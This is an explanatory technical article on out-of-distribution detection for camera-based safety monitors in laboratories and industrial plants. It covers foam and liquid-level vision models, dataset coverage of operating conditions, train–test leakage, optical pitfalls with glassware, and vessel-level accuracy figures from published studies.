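# Out-of-distribution detection for camera-based safety monitors in laboratories and industrial plants

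## What a camera-based safety monitor does, and how it leaves its training distribution

A camera-based safety monitor uses a camera and a trained vision model to watch a process or a room and raise an alarm when the images show something dangerous. In a laboratory, the danger may be foam rising towards a vent, a spill on the bench or a missing lab coat. In a plant, it may be a fire, a worker without a helmet or liquid flooding a packed column. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) set out to detect this flooding with a digital camera in *Convolutional Neural Network-Based Machine Vision for Non-Destructive Detection of Flooding*. Unlike many other sensors, a camera doesn't have to touch the process it monitors. Probes inside a bioreactor, for example, become coated and then give false foam readings.

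The model behind the camera is trained on a finite set of images, and its *training distribution* is the range and frequency of scenes those images came from. A new reaction, vessel or lamp can take the view outside that range, and the model then goes on producing answers in the usual form, without marking them as less reliable. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection adds a second component, the *OOD detector*, which measures how closely the current images resemble the training images. It raises an *OOD alarm* when the resemblance is too weak to rely on the monitor. A *hazard alarm* is the monitor's own report of danger. Research papers often call the OOD detector a "monitor", as does *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey that draws mainly on driving and robotics.

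### From camera to hazard alarm

Foam in a bioreactor can build up within minutes, block the exhaust filter, over-pressurise the vessel and ruin the batch. Austerjost and colleagues at the equipment maker Sartorius (2021) built a foam monitor from a smartphone and an action camera, which they fixed with suction cups to the window in front of a row of 250-millilitre vessels. They cropped each image to the vessel and passed it to a small standard neural network, ResNet-18, which returned "foam" or "no foam". Such a model is a *classifier*, which gives one label to the whole image, usually with a probability. On 672 images from a video not used in training, precision (the share of foam reports that were right) and recall (the share of foamy images that the model found) were both about 97%.

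A *segmentation model* assigns a class to every pixel, so an operator can use it to measure foam height, which a two-label classifier doesn't allow. *Longitudinal Multi-Batch Characterisation of Beer Wort Fermentation Foam Using Image-Based Semantic Segmentation* (Sipos, Ketney and colleagues, 2026) divided images of a two-litre glass fermenter into foam, liquid, metal, background and other classes, and calculated the foam height in millimetres from the result. *Instance segmentation* also separates individual objects, and returns a class, a mask (the pixels that belong to the object) and a bounding box for each one.

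*Phase-Interface Instance Segmentation as a Visual Sensor for Laboratory Process Monitoring* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses instance segmentation to find the glass vessel and then the boundaries between gas, liquid and solid inside it. The gas–liquid boundary gives the liquid level, and a boundary between two liquids shows whether the layers in a separating funnel have settled. Other laboratory systems track several signs at once. HeinSight 2.0 (El-Khawaldeh and colleagues, 2023), for example, tracks liquid level, turbidity, solids and colour. All of this is difficult because glass bends and reflects light, and the boundary the model needs is often a faint, thin line.

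An *object detector* draws a labelled box around each object it finds, so its output is more detailed than a classifier's but less detailed than a segmentation model's. *Automation of Monitoring Compliance with Technological Regulations* (Sidorov, Zaripov and colleagues, 2026) describes an industrial monitor that uses an object detector to check that workers filling road tankers with petroleum products carry out the steps in the approved order. The detector, a version of the widely used YOLO family, detects four classes: truck, person, loading arm (the pipe that goes into the tank) and transfer bridge (the gangway that folds down onto the truck).

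The software applies simple rules to the boxes to decide when to raise an alarm. It treats the bridge as parked if the bridge's box is taller than it is wide, and as down if the box is wide and overlaps the truck's box. A new state counts only after it has lasted at least five consecutive frames, so a single bad frame can't change the state. The software detects the tanker's grounding through an electrical signal from the filling station, without a camera. It compares the sequence of events with the approved one, and if the order is wrong, it notifies the operator and saves the video.

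In forty hours on a working site the system issued 74 notifications, of which manual checks confirmed 67. The control log held 76 deviations, so the system missed nine. (The paper gives a false-alarm rate of 1.8 an hour, but that is roughly the rate of all 74 notifications. Seven false ones in forty hours make about 0.18 an hour.) These are respectable figures for a prototype, though the paper does not break the forty hours down by time of day, and time of day turns out to matter a great deal. Sidorov and colleagues also ran the detector on two days of continuous footage and scored it hour by hour with mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the right objects in the right places without inventing others:

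| Hour | Truck | Person | Loading arm | Transfer bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 22:00 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 02:00 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

Sidorov and colleagues blame the glare of site lamps pointing towards the camera more than the darkness. A human operator could not reliably make out the objects in those pictures either, so more night-time training images may not be enough. Their proposed remedies include moving the lamps and fitting polarising filters. Until someone has tested such measures, the group treats night-time monitoring as beyond the prototype's capabilities.

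The downstream software records that the tanker has left when the detector finds no truck for a set number of frames. It therefore also records a departure when glare hides a truck that is still there. The five-frame rule doesn't prevent this error, because the glare lasts all night.

### Why a finite set of images limits the model

In a smaller, hypothetical installation, a camera watches a one-litre jacketed glass reactor, a double-walled vessel with heating or cooling fluid between the walls, and a classifier labels each image "foam" or "no foam". The chemists who set it up trained it only on photographs of clear and pale mixtures under the ceiling LEDs. The monitor works well for months. Then one person runs a dark suspension, another clips a new lamp to the fume hood, and a third swaps the reactor for a different flask. Each change introduces a *coverage gap*, a condition that occurs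 in use but is absent or rare in the training images.

Training adjusts the network *f* until its average error on the training images is small:

(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of the n images, yᵢ is its correct label, and L is a penalty for a wrong answer. The sum includes only these n images, so many networks could reach the same low value and still classify the dark suspension differently. The formula does not favour the one that classifies it correctly. If a bright band above a pale liquid was enough to separate foam from no foam in training, the network may rely on that band, and brown foam on a black slurry may not have one.

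A large dataset can still contain very few examples of some classes. The images that Li and colleagues collected contain 3,637 labelled gas–liquid boundaries but only seven between two solids, too few to evaluate that class. Sipos and colleagues report a more worrying result for early warning of foam. They trained a model on seven fermentations, used two more to decide when to stop training, and tested it on three others in the same type of set-up, with a fixed camera position and a blacked-out enclosure. On images with little foam, the model detected 7.4% of the foam. Penalising missed pixels more heavily during training raised this to 31.8%. Unfamiliar batches cannot fully explain the poor detection, because there were only 142 training images and foam pixels were scarce among them. Still, an early alarm has to detect a thin first layer of foam, and keeping the camera and lighting steady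 was not enough to ensure that.

Networks also pick up incidental cues. Suppose that every foaming run in the reactor's training set took place with the fume-hood window down. The window's reflection would then predict foam as well as the foam itself does, and training would not favor one cue over the other. Austerjost guarded against this by filming eight experiments that covered every combination of two fill volumes, dye or no dye, and bench light on or off. Even so, heat maps showed that the regions contributing most to each answer lay at the surface of the liquid when the classifier was right and elsewhere in the vessel when it was wrong. This is consistent with a reliance on incidental cues but does not prove it, since a heat map shows which regions contributed to an answer but not why.

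One might hope that the model's own probability would drop in unfamiliar conditions. Often it need not. A two-label classifier typically computes the probability of foam as

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where z is the network's final score. A z of 0 gives 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88 and a z of 6 gives 0.998. The score grows with distance from the boundary that training drew between "foam" and "no foam". It contains no term for distance from the training images. A picture unlike anything in the training set can land a long way from that boundary, on either side, and come out as near-certain foam or near-certain calm. Ferreira and colleagues list this overconfidence among the main reasons why raw output scores cannot serve to detect failures, although they state it as an established problem and do not test it themselves.

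### Two kinds of shift

In *covariate shift*, familiar things look different but their correct labels stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the usual formal definition, in which the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, does not. Its example is a model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The paper attributes such shifts to faulty equipment (a camera that has begun to blur), changes in the surroundings, and training data that were unbalanced from the start. The new lamp over the reactor causes a covariate shift because it changes how foam looks in the image but not whether it should be labelled as foam.

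*Semantic shift* occurs when a kind of object or event appears that was not among the training labels. A simple example is a hand in front of the lens, which Austerjost gives as a reason to add outlier detection to the foam monitor. The correct answer is "the vessel is out of view", but the classifier must return one of its two labels.

Whether a change is covariate shift or semantic shift depends on the model's labels. A different flask is covariate shift for the foam classifier, because "foam" and "no foam" still apply. The same flask is semantic shift for a model that also names the vessel but has no name for this one. The dark suspension can be covariate shift if it has foam on top, which is still foam, or semantic shift if it has a crust of floating solids, which has no label. Papers also use these terms differently. Ferreira and colleagues call unknown categories "novelty" and keep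 "semantic shift" for known objects with unusual attributes or positions, such as an overturned truck.

Another division by Hodge and colleagues may be more useful to the person who has to fix the problem. They illustrate it with a traffic-sign reader for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain the system was designed for. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training set has too few pictures of it. A third sign is in the training set, but the model failed to learn it. For the reactor monitor, the domain is set by its *operating conditions*, the written list of vessels, materials, lighting, camera positions and process states in which it is meant to work. If the list names only the one-litre reactor, nobody should use the monitor on the flask. If the list includes dark suspensions but the training set has no images of them, the remedy is to collect some. If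 the monitor misses pale foam of a kind common in the training set, more varied images will not help much, and the model needs work.

### A hazard, an unfamiliar image and a wrong prediction

People easily run these three together, and a monitor that looks safe on paper can owe its good appearance to the confusion. Each can occur without the other two:

- A hazard alone: a pale mixture foams up under the ceiling LEDs and the monitor raises its alarm. The scene is familiar and the answer is right.
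- An unfamiliar image alone: the new lamp shines on a calm, clear liquid and the monitor correctly reports no foam.
- A wrong prediction alone: under the usual lighting, a reflection on the glass passes for foam above a calm, pale mixture, and the monitor raises a false alarm.

The combination to fear is all three together, when the dark suspension foams and the monitor reports that all is calm.

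An OOD detector responds only to unfamiliar scenes, so it does not catch errors in familiar ones, which are not negligible. Austerjost's classifier was wrong about once in 48 images on a test video from the same set-up as its training images. The proposed fix was to average the answers over a second of video, on the assumption that errors occur at random times. That is sensible for brief flickers, but it fails for a dark suspension, because consecutive images look much the same and the classifier is likely to repeat its wrong answer thirty times a second for the rest of the run.

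Ferreira and colleagues conclude from the mismatch that researchers should grade detectors by how many wrong predictions they catch, however familiar the image. This criterion is hard to fault, since an installer cares about missed foam, not novelty. But counting errors requires the right answers, and nobody supplies those on a running reactor. A machine can estimate how unfamiliar an image is without knowing whether there is foam, so unfamiliarity remains the signal used in practice, though it is imperfect.

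### Measuring how well a detector separates familiar from unfamiliar

An OOD detector computes an *OOD score* for each image, a number that should be higher the less the image resembles the training images. Suppose that a detector on the reactor camera gives these scores to ten images:

| Images | OOD scores |
|---|---|
| Five familiar (pale mixtures, ceiling LEDs) | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
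| Five unfamiliar (new lamp, other flask, dark suspension) | 0.25, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Five images of each kind make 25 pairs. The unfamiliar image at 0.25 scores higher than three familiar ones, the one at 0.55 scores higher than four, and the remaining three score higher than all five. That makes 22 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.88. A perfect detector reaches 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

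*FPR95* is the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. With only five unfamiliar images, 95% means all five, so the threshold must drop to 0.25. Two of the five familiar images score above that, at 0.30 and 0.60, so FPR95 is 40%. Although its AUROC looked good, this detector would raise about 24 false OOD alarms per hour of normal work on a camera that takes one picture a minute.

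Catching the unfamiliar image at 0.25 accounts for half of the false flags. Raising the threshold to 0.55 reduces them to one in five but lets that image through, and if it shows the dark suspension, the detector has missed the condition it was most needed for. AUROC and FPR95 don't reflect how serious that miss is, because both count every unfamiliar image equally. They also don't measure whether the monitor's answers are correct, so a detector could have an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of zero even if the monitor misreads every familiar image.

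## List the operating conditions and check the training images against them

An image is out of distribution only relative to the training images, so whoever installs a monitor first has to list the conditions those images should cover. *Computer vision-based recognition of liquid surfaces and phase boundaries in transparent vessels* (2014), an early study of liquid-level detection, includes such a list in a single paragraph. It describes the glassware, liquids and camera used for the study's 147 photographs, and the black curtain fabric behind and beneath every vessel. Anyone who wants to use the method in a cluttered fume hood can see from this description that the study didn't test it there.

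### Factors, ranges and tags

The list of operating conditions begins with whatever can change the picture. For the foam monitor on the one-litre reactor, it might look like this:

| Factor | Range to cover | Source of the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel | Six named vessels, including the jacketed reactor and the flask | Run record |
| Colour and turbidity | Clear, pale and cloudy, dark solution, dark suspension | A person looking at the images |
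| Foam | Present or absent | The training label |
| Lighting | Ceiling LEDs, LEDs with hood lamp, hood lamp alone, daylight, night lighting | Note made at recording |
| Camera position | Front, left, above | Installation log |
| Fill level | 20–80% | Run record or dosing pump |
| Stirring | Off to 600 rpm | Reactor log |
| Background | Hood window up or down | Note made at recording |
| Occlusion | Clean glass, condensation, splashes | A person looking at the images |

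Industrial sites need more rows. *From Detection to Prediction*, a review of fault detection on conveyor belts, mentions dust and fog alongside variable lighting.

Each range needs limits that a colleague could check, such as "ceiling LEDs on, no lamp within a metre of the vessel" rather than "normal lighting". Numerical factors such as fill level need to be divided into bands, with separate bands for the extremes, because foam in a vessel that is 80% full has little room to rise before it reaches the vent.

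One set of tags usually covers a whole run, and the equipment may already log some of them, which reduces the work of tagging. In *Keeping an “eye” on the experiment*, El-khawaldeh, Guy and colleagues (2023) connected their HeinSight 2.0 vision system to reactor software that records temperature, stirring rate and the volume of solvent added. On such a reactor, nobody has to enter the stirring tags by hand. People tend to forget to record lighting and background, which are hard to reconstruct a year later.

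### Counting what is missing

Take four of these factors: 6 vessels, 5 lightings, 3 camera positions and 8 mixture appearances (the four kinds of colour and turbidity, each with and without foam). They make 6 × 5 × 8 × 3 = 720 combinations, more than most laboratories will ever photograph. The number of pairs of factor values is far smaller:

6×5 + 6×8 + 6×3 + 5×8 + 5×3 + 8×3 = 175

Each scene contains six of these pairs (vessel with lighting, vessel with mixture, and so on), so 48 well-chosen scenes can cover all 175. The set has one scene for each combination of a vessel, numbered v from 0 to 5, and a mixture, numbered m from 0 to 7. The number of the lighting condition is the remainder when v + m is divided by 5, and the number of the camera position is the remainder when v + 2m is divided by 3. No smaller set can cover every pair, because there are 48 pairs of vessel and mixture and each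 scene shows only one of them.

The monitor's original training images cover only 15 of the 175 pairs. They show one vessel under one lighting condition, from one camera position (we assume), with clear and pale mixtures that foam or stay calm. Even if the foam classifier scored very well on held-out pictures of the same kind, the other 160 pairs would still be missing from the training images.

Covering every pair ensures that the training images include each combination of two values at least once. If foam on a dark suspension looks odd under the hood lamp, the network can learn this from the training images. Because foam is part of the mixture appearance, every lamp, vessel and camera position occurs both with and without foam, which makes it harder for the network to rely on one of them to predict foam.

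48 scenes cannot cover every combination of three conditions. The same four factors make 594 such combinations, and 48 scenes can contain at most 192 of them. Suppose the curved wall of the flask throws the hood lamp's reflection across the surface, and the reflection hides foam only when the liquid is dark. The training set could contain the flask with the lamp, the lamp with the dark suspension, and the dark suspension in the flask, but never all three together. Where missing the foam would be dangerous, such triples are worth listing by hand and photographing in full.

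The network may learn nothing from a single scene, since one dark suspension among thousands of pale mixtures barely changes the average error. The audit should therefore record how many separate runs contain each pair of conditions, because three thousand frames from one run are closer to one example than to three thousand.

Each additional factor makes the table larger. Three bands of fill level would raise the 720 combinations to 2,160 and the 175 pairs to 241. Factors can also be removed physically. El-khawaldeh and colleagues put the webcam in a 3D-printed enclosure that fixed its position and blocked outside light, and they used the same camera model for training, testing and operation. They considered adjusting the brightness of training images artificially, but judged that this might not cover every lighting condition, and shadows, highlights and glare cause further problems. With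 one lighting condition and one camera position, the reactor example shrinks to 48 combinations, so the 48 scenes that covered only the pairs in an open fume hood would cover every combination.

If a cell in the table is empty, the installer can collect images for that condition (synthetic images may fill some cells), change the equipment so that the condition can't occur, or remove it from the operating conditions and tell the users. The installer should not leave the condition on the list without images.

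### What existing datasets document

Most laboratories start with some existing images. A public dataset can help fill the table only if its makers recorded the conditions in which the images were taken.

Eppel, Xu and colleagues (2020) released Vector-LabPics, a set of 2,187 images of materials in mostly transparent vessels. Annotators outlined each vessel and each material phase, and marked fill level, corks and labels. Models trained on it did well on liquids and solids but relatively poorly on mixtures with several phases, such as separating liquids. The project's page, *The Vector-LabPics Dataset*, now describes 7,900 images and more than twenty kinds of vessel, but doesn't list jacketed reactors unless "heating vessel" covers them. The dataset has tags for foam, suspensions, magnetic stirrers and a disturbed view, but none for lighting, background or camera position. Li and colleagues,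 who built the CTG 2.0 dataset, describe the backgrounds in the original release as relatively simple. Although some of the pictures came from cameras in Toronto teaching laboratories, many came from chemists who share good photographs of their experiments online, so I would expect the collection to have few dull, badly lit or half-obscured vessels.

A class can score low because it has too few training images or because it is hard to segment. Eppel, Xu and Aspuru-Guzik (2021), in *Computer vision for liquid samples in hospitals and medical labs*, scored their model with panoptic quality, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding a region and outlining it well. Gel scored 0.89 when they ignored the predicted class and zero when the class had to be correct. The model could find gel but not recognise it, and they attribute this sort of gap to the rarity of the class. Foam scored about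 0.2 either way, which they explain by its tendency to form a narrow band or small scattered patches that are hard to segment. More images of gel would probably improve its score, but for foam, moving the camera closer may help more than adding images from the same distance.

HeinSight 2.0 has the narrowest and most clearly stated operating conditions of these systems: one 100-millilitre reactor, one webcam model and one enclosure. Details of the training images are in the article's supplement. Much of the demonstration uses acetaminophen, a white solid, in acetonitrile, a colourless solvent, so it offers little evidence about dark suspensions.

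Its successor, HeinSight 4.0, is meant for more kinds of equipment. *HeinSight4.0 Dataset and Models for Dynamic Monitoring of Chemical Experiments* (2025) lists 6,031 images taken from videos, with five classes: empty air, air with residue on the glass, clear liquid, cloudy liquid and solid. Foam has no class, so it is a semantic shift for this model even if the videos show many foaming vessels. A second set of 6,523 images is for detecting the vessels. The software's package page, *HeinSight4.0*, lists vials and the EasyMax reactor as the vessels used in testing, and the preprint, *Closed-Loop* (2025), reports deployment at two institutions with different robots. These deployments are encouraging, but they don't establish the error rate in a third laboratory.

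*Real-world chemistry lab image dataset for equipment recognition across 25 apparatus categories* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset with the most deliberate variation. The team photographed 25 types of apparatus in Dhaka with four smartphones, taking 4,599 images in all. Each of the 100 pairs of apparatus and phone has at least 42 labelled objects, so the dataset has full pairwise coverage of those two factors. The team also varied lighting, background and angle, but the metadata records only the phone, so nobody can count how many images cover each of those other conditions. The number of sites is also unclear, because the article names two and *ChemEq25* (2025), a deposit that appears to hold the same images, names three.

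| Factor | Vector-LabPics | HeinSight 2.0 | HeinSight 4.0 | 25 apparatus types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel | Tagged | One reactor | Separate vessel images | Tagged |
| Mixture | Tagged, including foam | Several phases, no foam output | Five classes, no foam | No tag |
| Lighting | No tag | Held constant | Not stated | Varied, no tag |
| Background | No tag | Fixed view of reactor | Not stated | Varied, no tag |
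| Camera | No tag | One model, fixed position | Not stated | Phone tagged, angle not |
| Origin of image | Source file for each image | Videos of own set-up | Videos | No site tag |

### Keeping each run on one side of the split

The last row of the table matters most when testing a model. Developers train on one part of a dataset and test on the rest, and the test is informative only if the test images are new to the model. Neighbouring frames of a video are near-copies of each other. If developers hold out a random tenth of a video's frames, about 99% of the held-out frames will have an immediate neighbour in the training set (the chance that both neighbours were also held out is 0.1 × 0.1). A network can then score well by remembering a particular flask, reflection or smear on the glass. This is called *leakage*, because information from the test images has reached the model through their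 near-copies in the training set.

HeinSight 4.0's images come from videos, with 90% used for training and 10% for validation. It is unclear from the dataset's record whether all frames from a video went into the same set. If they didn't, the validation scores may be inflated. Anyone reusing the images should find out, or split them again with each video's frames kept together.

The documentation of the Dhaka dataset is more explicit. Hossain and colleagues shuffled the images without regard to grouping, to avoid bias from sorted data, and assigned 70% to training, 20% to validation and 10% to testing. According to *ChemEq25*, they had photographed each item from several angles. If an item appears in four photographs, the chance that a test photograph has at least one of the other three in the training set is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Shuffling balances the classes, as they intended, but it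 also means that the best model's mean average precision of 0.992 mostly measures recognition of items it was trained on from another angle, so one can't use it to predict performance in a different laboratory. A user may be able to fix this by grouping photographs taken within minutes of each other and splitting the set again, if the other file names contain a date and a time to the second, as the one in the sample record does.

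Which groups to keep together depends on the claim the installer wants to make:

- By run, to estimate performance on the next run with the same equipment. Sipos and colleagues did this when they kept three whole fermentations for testing.
- By vessel, to estimate performance on glassware that the model has never seen. With six vessels, one can train six times and leave out a different vessel each time.
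- By reaction, when chemists will bring new mixtures to the same reactor.
- By site, when the monitor will go to another building or plant.

These groups overlap because one vessel is used for many reactions. To test a new vessel and a new reaction together, the test set should contain only images in which both are new, and the training set only images in which neither is. Images in which only one is new must be discarded. The calibration set also needs whole runs that appear in neither of the other sets, or its OOD scores will be lower than those in use.

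Work on crystal imaging includes both good and bad choices of test set. For its local test set, *AXIS* used one imaging session from each plate, so that the same experiment could not appear twice at different times. *Classification of crystallization outcomes using deep convolutional neural networks* had 493,214 images from five institutions and documented the imaging equipment at each, which made the data well suited to holding out one institution for testing. It used a random test set instead, so its result does not show how well the model would work at a sixth institution. Edge Impulse's *Vial tubes*, a much smaller dataset of 747 images of vials with green liquid, does better on one factor, the background. Its metadata records the background, and the training images have five backgrounds while the test images have nine, so at least four of the nine are new to the model.

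### Conditions that need no learned detector

Software can check some of the listed conditions on every image with simple arithmetic, and others before the run begins. A failed check can raise an OOD alarm just as a learned detector would, but it also shows the operator which condition failed.

Brightness is the mean of the pixel values, which usually run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Exposure problems appear as a large share of pixels at either end of the scale, where the camera has lost detail that no model can recover. Limits for both values can be set from the tagged training images. If their means lie between 95 and 140 and today's image has a mean of 170, something has changed. A lamp from the side can brighten half the picture while the camera's automatic exposure darkens the rest, leaving the mean unchanged. Locking the exposure and computing the values separately for, say, nine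 tiles of the image helps catch such changes. The tanker-filling monitor of Sidorov and colleagues is not fit for night use, so a first check there could use the time of day.

A common measure of focus compares each pixel I(x, y) with its four neighbours:

D(x, y) = I(x+1, y) + I(x−1, y) + I(x, y+1) + I(x, y−1) − 4·I(x, y)

D is large at sharp edges and close to zero in smooth areas, so its variance over a patch of the image falls as the patch blurs. The patch should be a printed target fixed beside the vessel, because a clear liquid has hardly any edges even in perfect focus, and if the patch showed the vessel's contents, a change in the mixture would look like a change in the lens. Software can also use the target to check whether someone has knocked the camera, by finding the target's corners in each image and comparing their coordinates with those recorded at installation. If the target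 has disappeared, something is probably blocking the camera's view of it.

Filters that developers apply to training images should also run in the live system. Hossain and colleagues reasonably removed blurry pictures during cleaning, but a model trained on the remaining images has not learned to handle blur, so the live system needs a focus check to keep blurred images away from it. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025), which covers bubble detection in pipettes, describes a quick check that removes frames that are off-centre or lack the pipette tip, while a person reviews the borderline ones. Running the same check on the live camera would keep such frames from the bubble detector.

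The earliest warning can come from the recipe. Before a run starts, software can compare the vessel and reagents in the electronic record with the written list. If the recipe includes palladium on carbon, a black powder used as a catalyst, the mixture will be a dark suspension, and the software can warn the chemist that the foam monitor doesn't cover it before anything is in the flask. This works only if people keep the record accurate, and someone who swaps the reactor for another flask at the last minute may well not update it. It also covers only what the chemist planned. An unexpected crust of floating solids can form from approved reagents in an approved vessel, in a sharp and well-exposed image, and pass all of these checks.

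## Test how the monitor fails with new vessels, reactions and lighting

The monitor may misread an image even if it passes all of these checks. With glassware, the cause is often optical, and more training images won't fix some optical problems. It therefore makes sense to look at what reaches the camera before deciding what to test.

### What glass and liquid do to the light

Light bends as it passes between air, glass and liquid, so a round vessel full of liquid acts as a lens. A cylinder of water 10 cm across focuses distant light about 5 cm behind its back wall, and objects further back than that appear reversed from left to right. A spherical flask turns them upside down as well. The air above the liquid barely distorts the background, so a network can learn to find the liquid surface from the sudden change in the background. This method fails when someone changes the vessel or puts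 a plain white board behind it.

Glass also reflects. For light that strikes a surface at right angles, the reflected share is

R = ((n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂))²

where n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indices of the two materials, which measure how much each one slows light. Between air (1.00) and glass (about 1.5) the share is 4%, enough for a lamp's reflection to turn pixels white. A cylindrical wall squeezes that reflection into an upright streak and a spherical flask shrinks it to a spot, so the same lamp leaves a different mark on each vessel.

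The formula also shows why two clear liquids are hard to tell apart. A water surface (refractive index 1.33) reflects 2% of the light arriving from the air. The boundary between water and ethyl acetate (1.37), a common solvent for extracting products from water, reflects about 0.02%. The lamp's reflection from the glass is nearly 200 times as strong as its reflection from that boundary. Li and colleagues consider the task close to unsolvable from a single colour image, and suggest backlighting, polarised light, a second viewing angle or another kind of sensor. The reflection figures support their view, though they illustrate it with example pictures rather than separate scores for each level of contrast.

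Even a surface between liquid and air can be faint. Water climbs the glass by a few millimetres and forms a curved rim, the meniscus. Most of the surface stays flat in a wide reactor, but nearly all of it is curved in a flask neck one centimetre across, where the camera picks up a small pattern of highlights that shifts when someone moves the lamp. The boundary looks like a thin line when the camera is level with the surface and like an ellipse when the camera is above it.

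Dark and opaque mixtures are easy to see, but they hide the background, the stirrer and any solids below the surface. Foam usually looks white because its bubble walls scatter light, but dye or fine black particles can remove the whiteness. Collapsed foam or a splash can dry on the glass to a film with a sharp horizontal edge that looks much like a liquid surface, well above the real one. Li and colleagues also blame wet glass for outlines that extend past the liquid onto the vessel wall. A test should therefore include the same vessel clean, fogged with condensation and dirty from the previous run.

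### What the camera and the lamps add

Most cameras adjust their exposure to keep the average brightness steady, which can hide details when the vessel's contents fill most of the image. Suppose that, at a fixed exposure, a black slurry has a pixel value of 10, the background 60 and the foam 120, and that they fill 80%, 15% and 5% of the image. The mean is 23. A camera set to a mean of 110 would brighten the image almost fivefold (ignoring the tone curve that most cameras apply). The foam and background would then both exceed the maximum value of 255 and appear equally white, so the monitor could not detect the edge of the foam, even though a person standing at the hood could see it.

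Thermal cameras have a similar function, automatic gain control. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) found that gain control can cause abrupt failures, in which a drone stays undetected after the contrast changes. This evidence comes from a different kind of camera and target, but it suggests testing the monitor during a change as well as in the steady conditions before and after it.

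Automatic white balance scales the red, green and blue channels to keep the picture neutral overall. If an orange solution fills most of the frame, the camera may add blue and tint white foam, which could affect any output that depends on colour. Li and colleagues' model includes a classifier that labels liquids as coloured or colourless, with 98.71% precision and 98.32% recall. It learned from labels that software had computed from the pixels' colour values, so a tint from the camera could make it label water as coloured.

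Lamps on a 50 Hz mains supply may brighten and dim 100 times a second. If the exposure is shorter than one 10-millisecond cycle, frames differ in brightness, and a camera that reads its sensor row by row records horizontal bands, which a monitor could mistake for liquid levels. An exposure of 10 milliseconds, or a whole multiple of it, averages out the flicker. On a 60 Hz supply, the cycle lasts 8.3 milliseconds. Daylight changes more slowly and comes from one side, so a monitor that passes a test at noon may still fail in late afternoon. At night, some surveillance cameras switch to near-infrared, and *A Multi-Stage Computer Vision Framework for Real-Time Fire Detection* identifies this switch as a weakness of fire models trained on visible light. It also lists indicator lamps, shiny surfaces and furnace glow as persistent causes of false alarms.

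### Accuracy by vessel type in CTG 2.0

The most detailed evidence of how much these effects matter in practice for glassware comes from CTG 2.0, the dataset of Li and colleagues. It has 3,668 images, taken from laboratory photographs, an earlier version of the dataset and public online videos. They contain 18,458 labelled objects in 30 categories, 23 of which are types of vessel. The team trained on 2,939 images and tested on the other 729.

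Their model extends YOLO11m-seg, a standard instance segmentation network, with two modules. One combines fine detail, such as the edge of a meniscus, with context from the whole vessel, so that a faint boundary doesn't break up halfway across. The other uses information along rows and columns to strengthen long, thin shapes and suppress reflections. The model processes about 14 images a second on a mid-range graphics card, which is fast enough to monitor foam or a settling mixture.

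The main score is based on intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true masks share divided by the total area they cover. If a boundary is labelled as a band 10 pixels high, and the predicted band is the same height but 2 pixels too low, the bands share 8 rows and cover 12 in total, so the IoU is 0.67. At 4 pixels too low, the IoU is 6/14, or 0.43. For a body of liquid 200 pixels high, the same 4-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.96, so the same error lowers the score much more for thin boundaries.

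Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall over all confidence levels. AP@0.5 counts a mask as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, and AP@0.5–0.95 is the mean of ten such scores, at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The two modules raised AP@0.5 from 77.98% to 84.40% and AP@0.5–0.95 from 49.68% to 58.43%. Gas–liquid boundaries, which a monitor needs to determine liquid level, had the lowest AP@0.5–0.95, at 51.12%, and the model found only two-thirds of them.

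| Vessel | Gas–liquid boundaries in the test | Recall | AP@0.5 | AP@0.5–0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-bottom flask | 50 | 97.87% | 96.54% | 71.49% |
| Conical flask | 73 | 95.31% | 91.28% | 65.20% |
| Beaker | 130 | 81.82% | 79.12% | 59.16% |
| Pear-shaped separating funnel | 37 | 96.77% | 95.17% | 49.74% |
| Test tube | 86 | 95.45% | 91.67% | 49.29% |
| Volumetric flask | 204 | 63.73% | 57.34% | 26.58% |

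The model performs worst by a wide margin on the volumetric flask, which has a round body and a long narrow neck, even though this vessel has the most test instances. If the training images have similar proportions, a shortage of examples can't be the reason. Li and colleagues point to the neck and shoulder, which concentrate reflections and reduce the boundary to a few pixels. The problem is milder in the separating funnel and the test tube, where the model nearly always finds the boundary but outlines it poorly. Poor outlines could be acceptable to an operator who only wants to know whether there is liquid, but missing more than a third of the boundaries in volumetric flasks would not be.

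Some of those misses may be errors in identifying the vessel, because this breakdown counts a boundary as found only if the model also identifies the vessel correctly. Mistaking a volumetric flask for another flask therefore lowers the score even when the model finds the boundary. Precision is also much lower here (24.53% for volumetric flasks) than for gas–liquid boundaries overall (93.50%), so the ranking of the vessels is a better guide than the exact percentages.

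The test images in Li and colleagues' table come from the same collection as the training images, and the paper doesn't describe withholding any vessel type from training. The 26.58% is therefore a score for a familiar type of vessel, even though the paper discusses the table under the heading of generalisation across glassware. A laboratory can't use the table to predict accuracy on an unfamiliar vessel, although a narrow neck is a good reason to expect low accuracy.

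### A new container, a new liquid, a new camera

Whether images of other containers help depends on a detail that is easy to overlook, namely which images each model was tested on. Sunwoo, Lee and Paik (2025), in *A Software-Defined Sensor System Using Semantic Segmentation for Monitoring Remaining Intravenous Fluids*, trained the same kind of network on 2,636 images of infusion containers, on the original Vector-LabPics images, and on a mixture of both. Mean IoU for the liquid was 92.15%, 65.58% and 86.11%. (The article's text gives 0.40 and 0.84 for the last two, in conflict with its table.)

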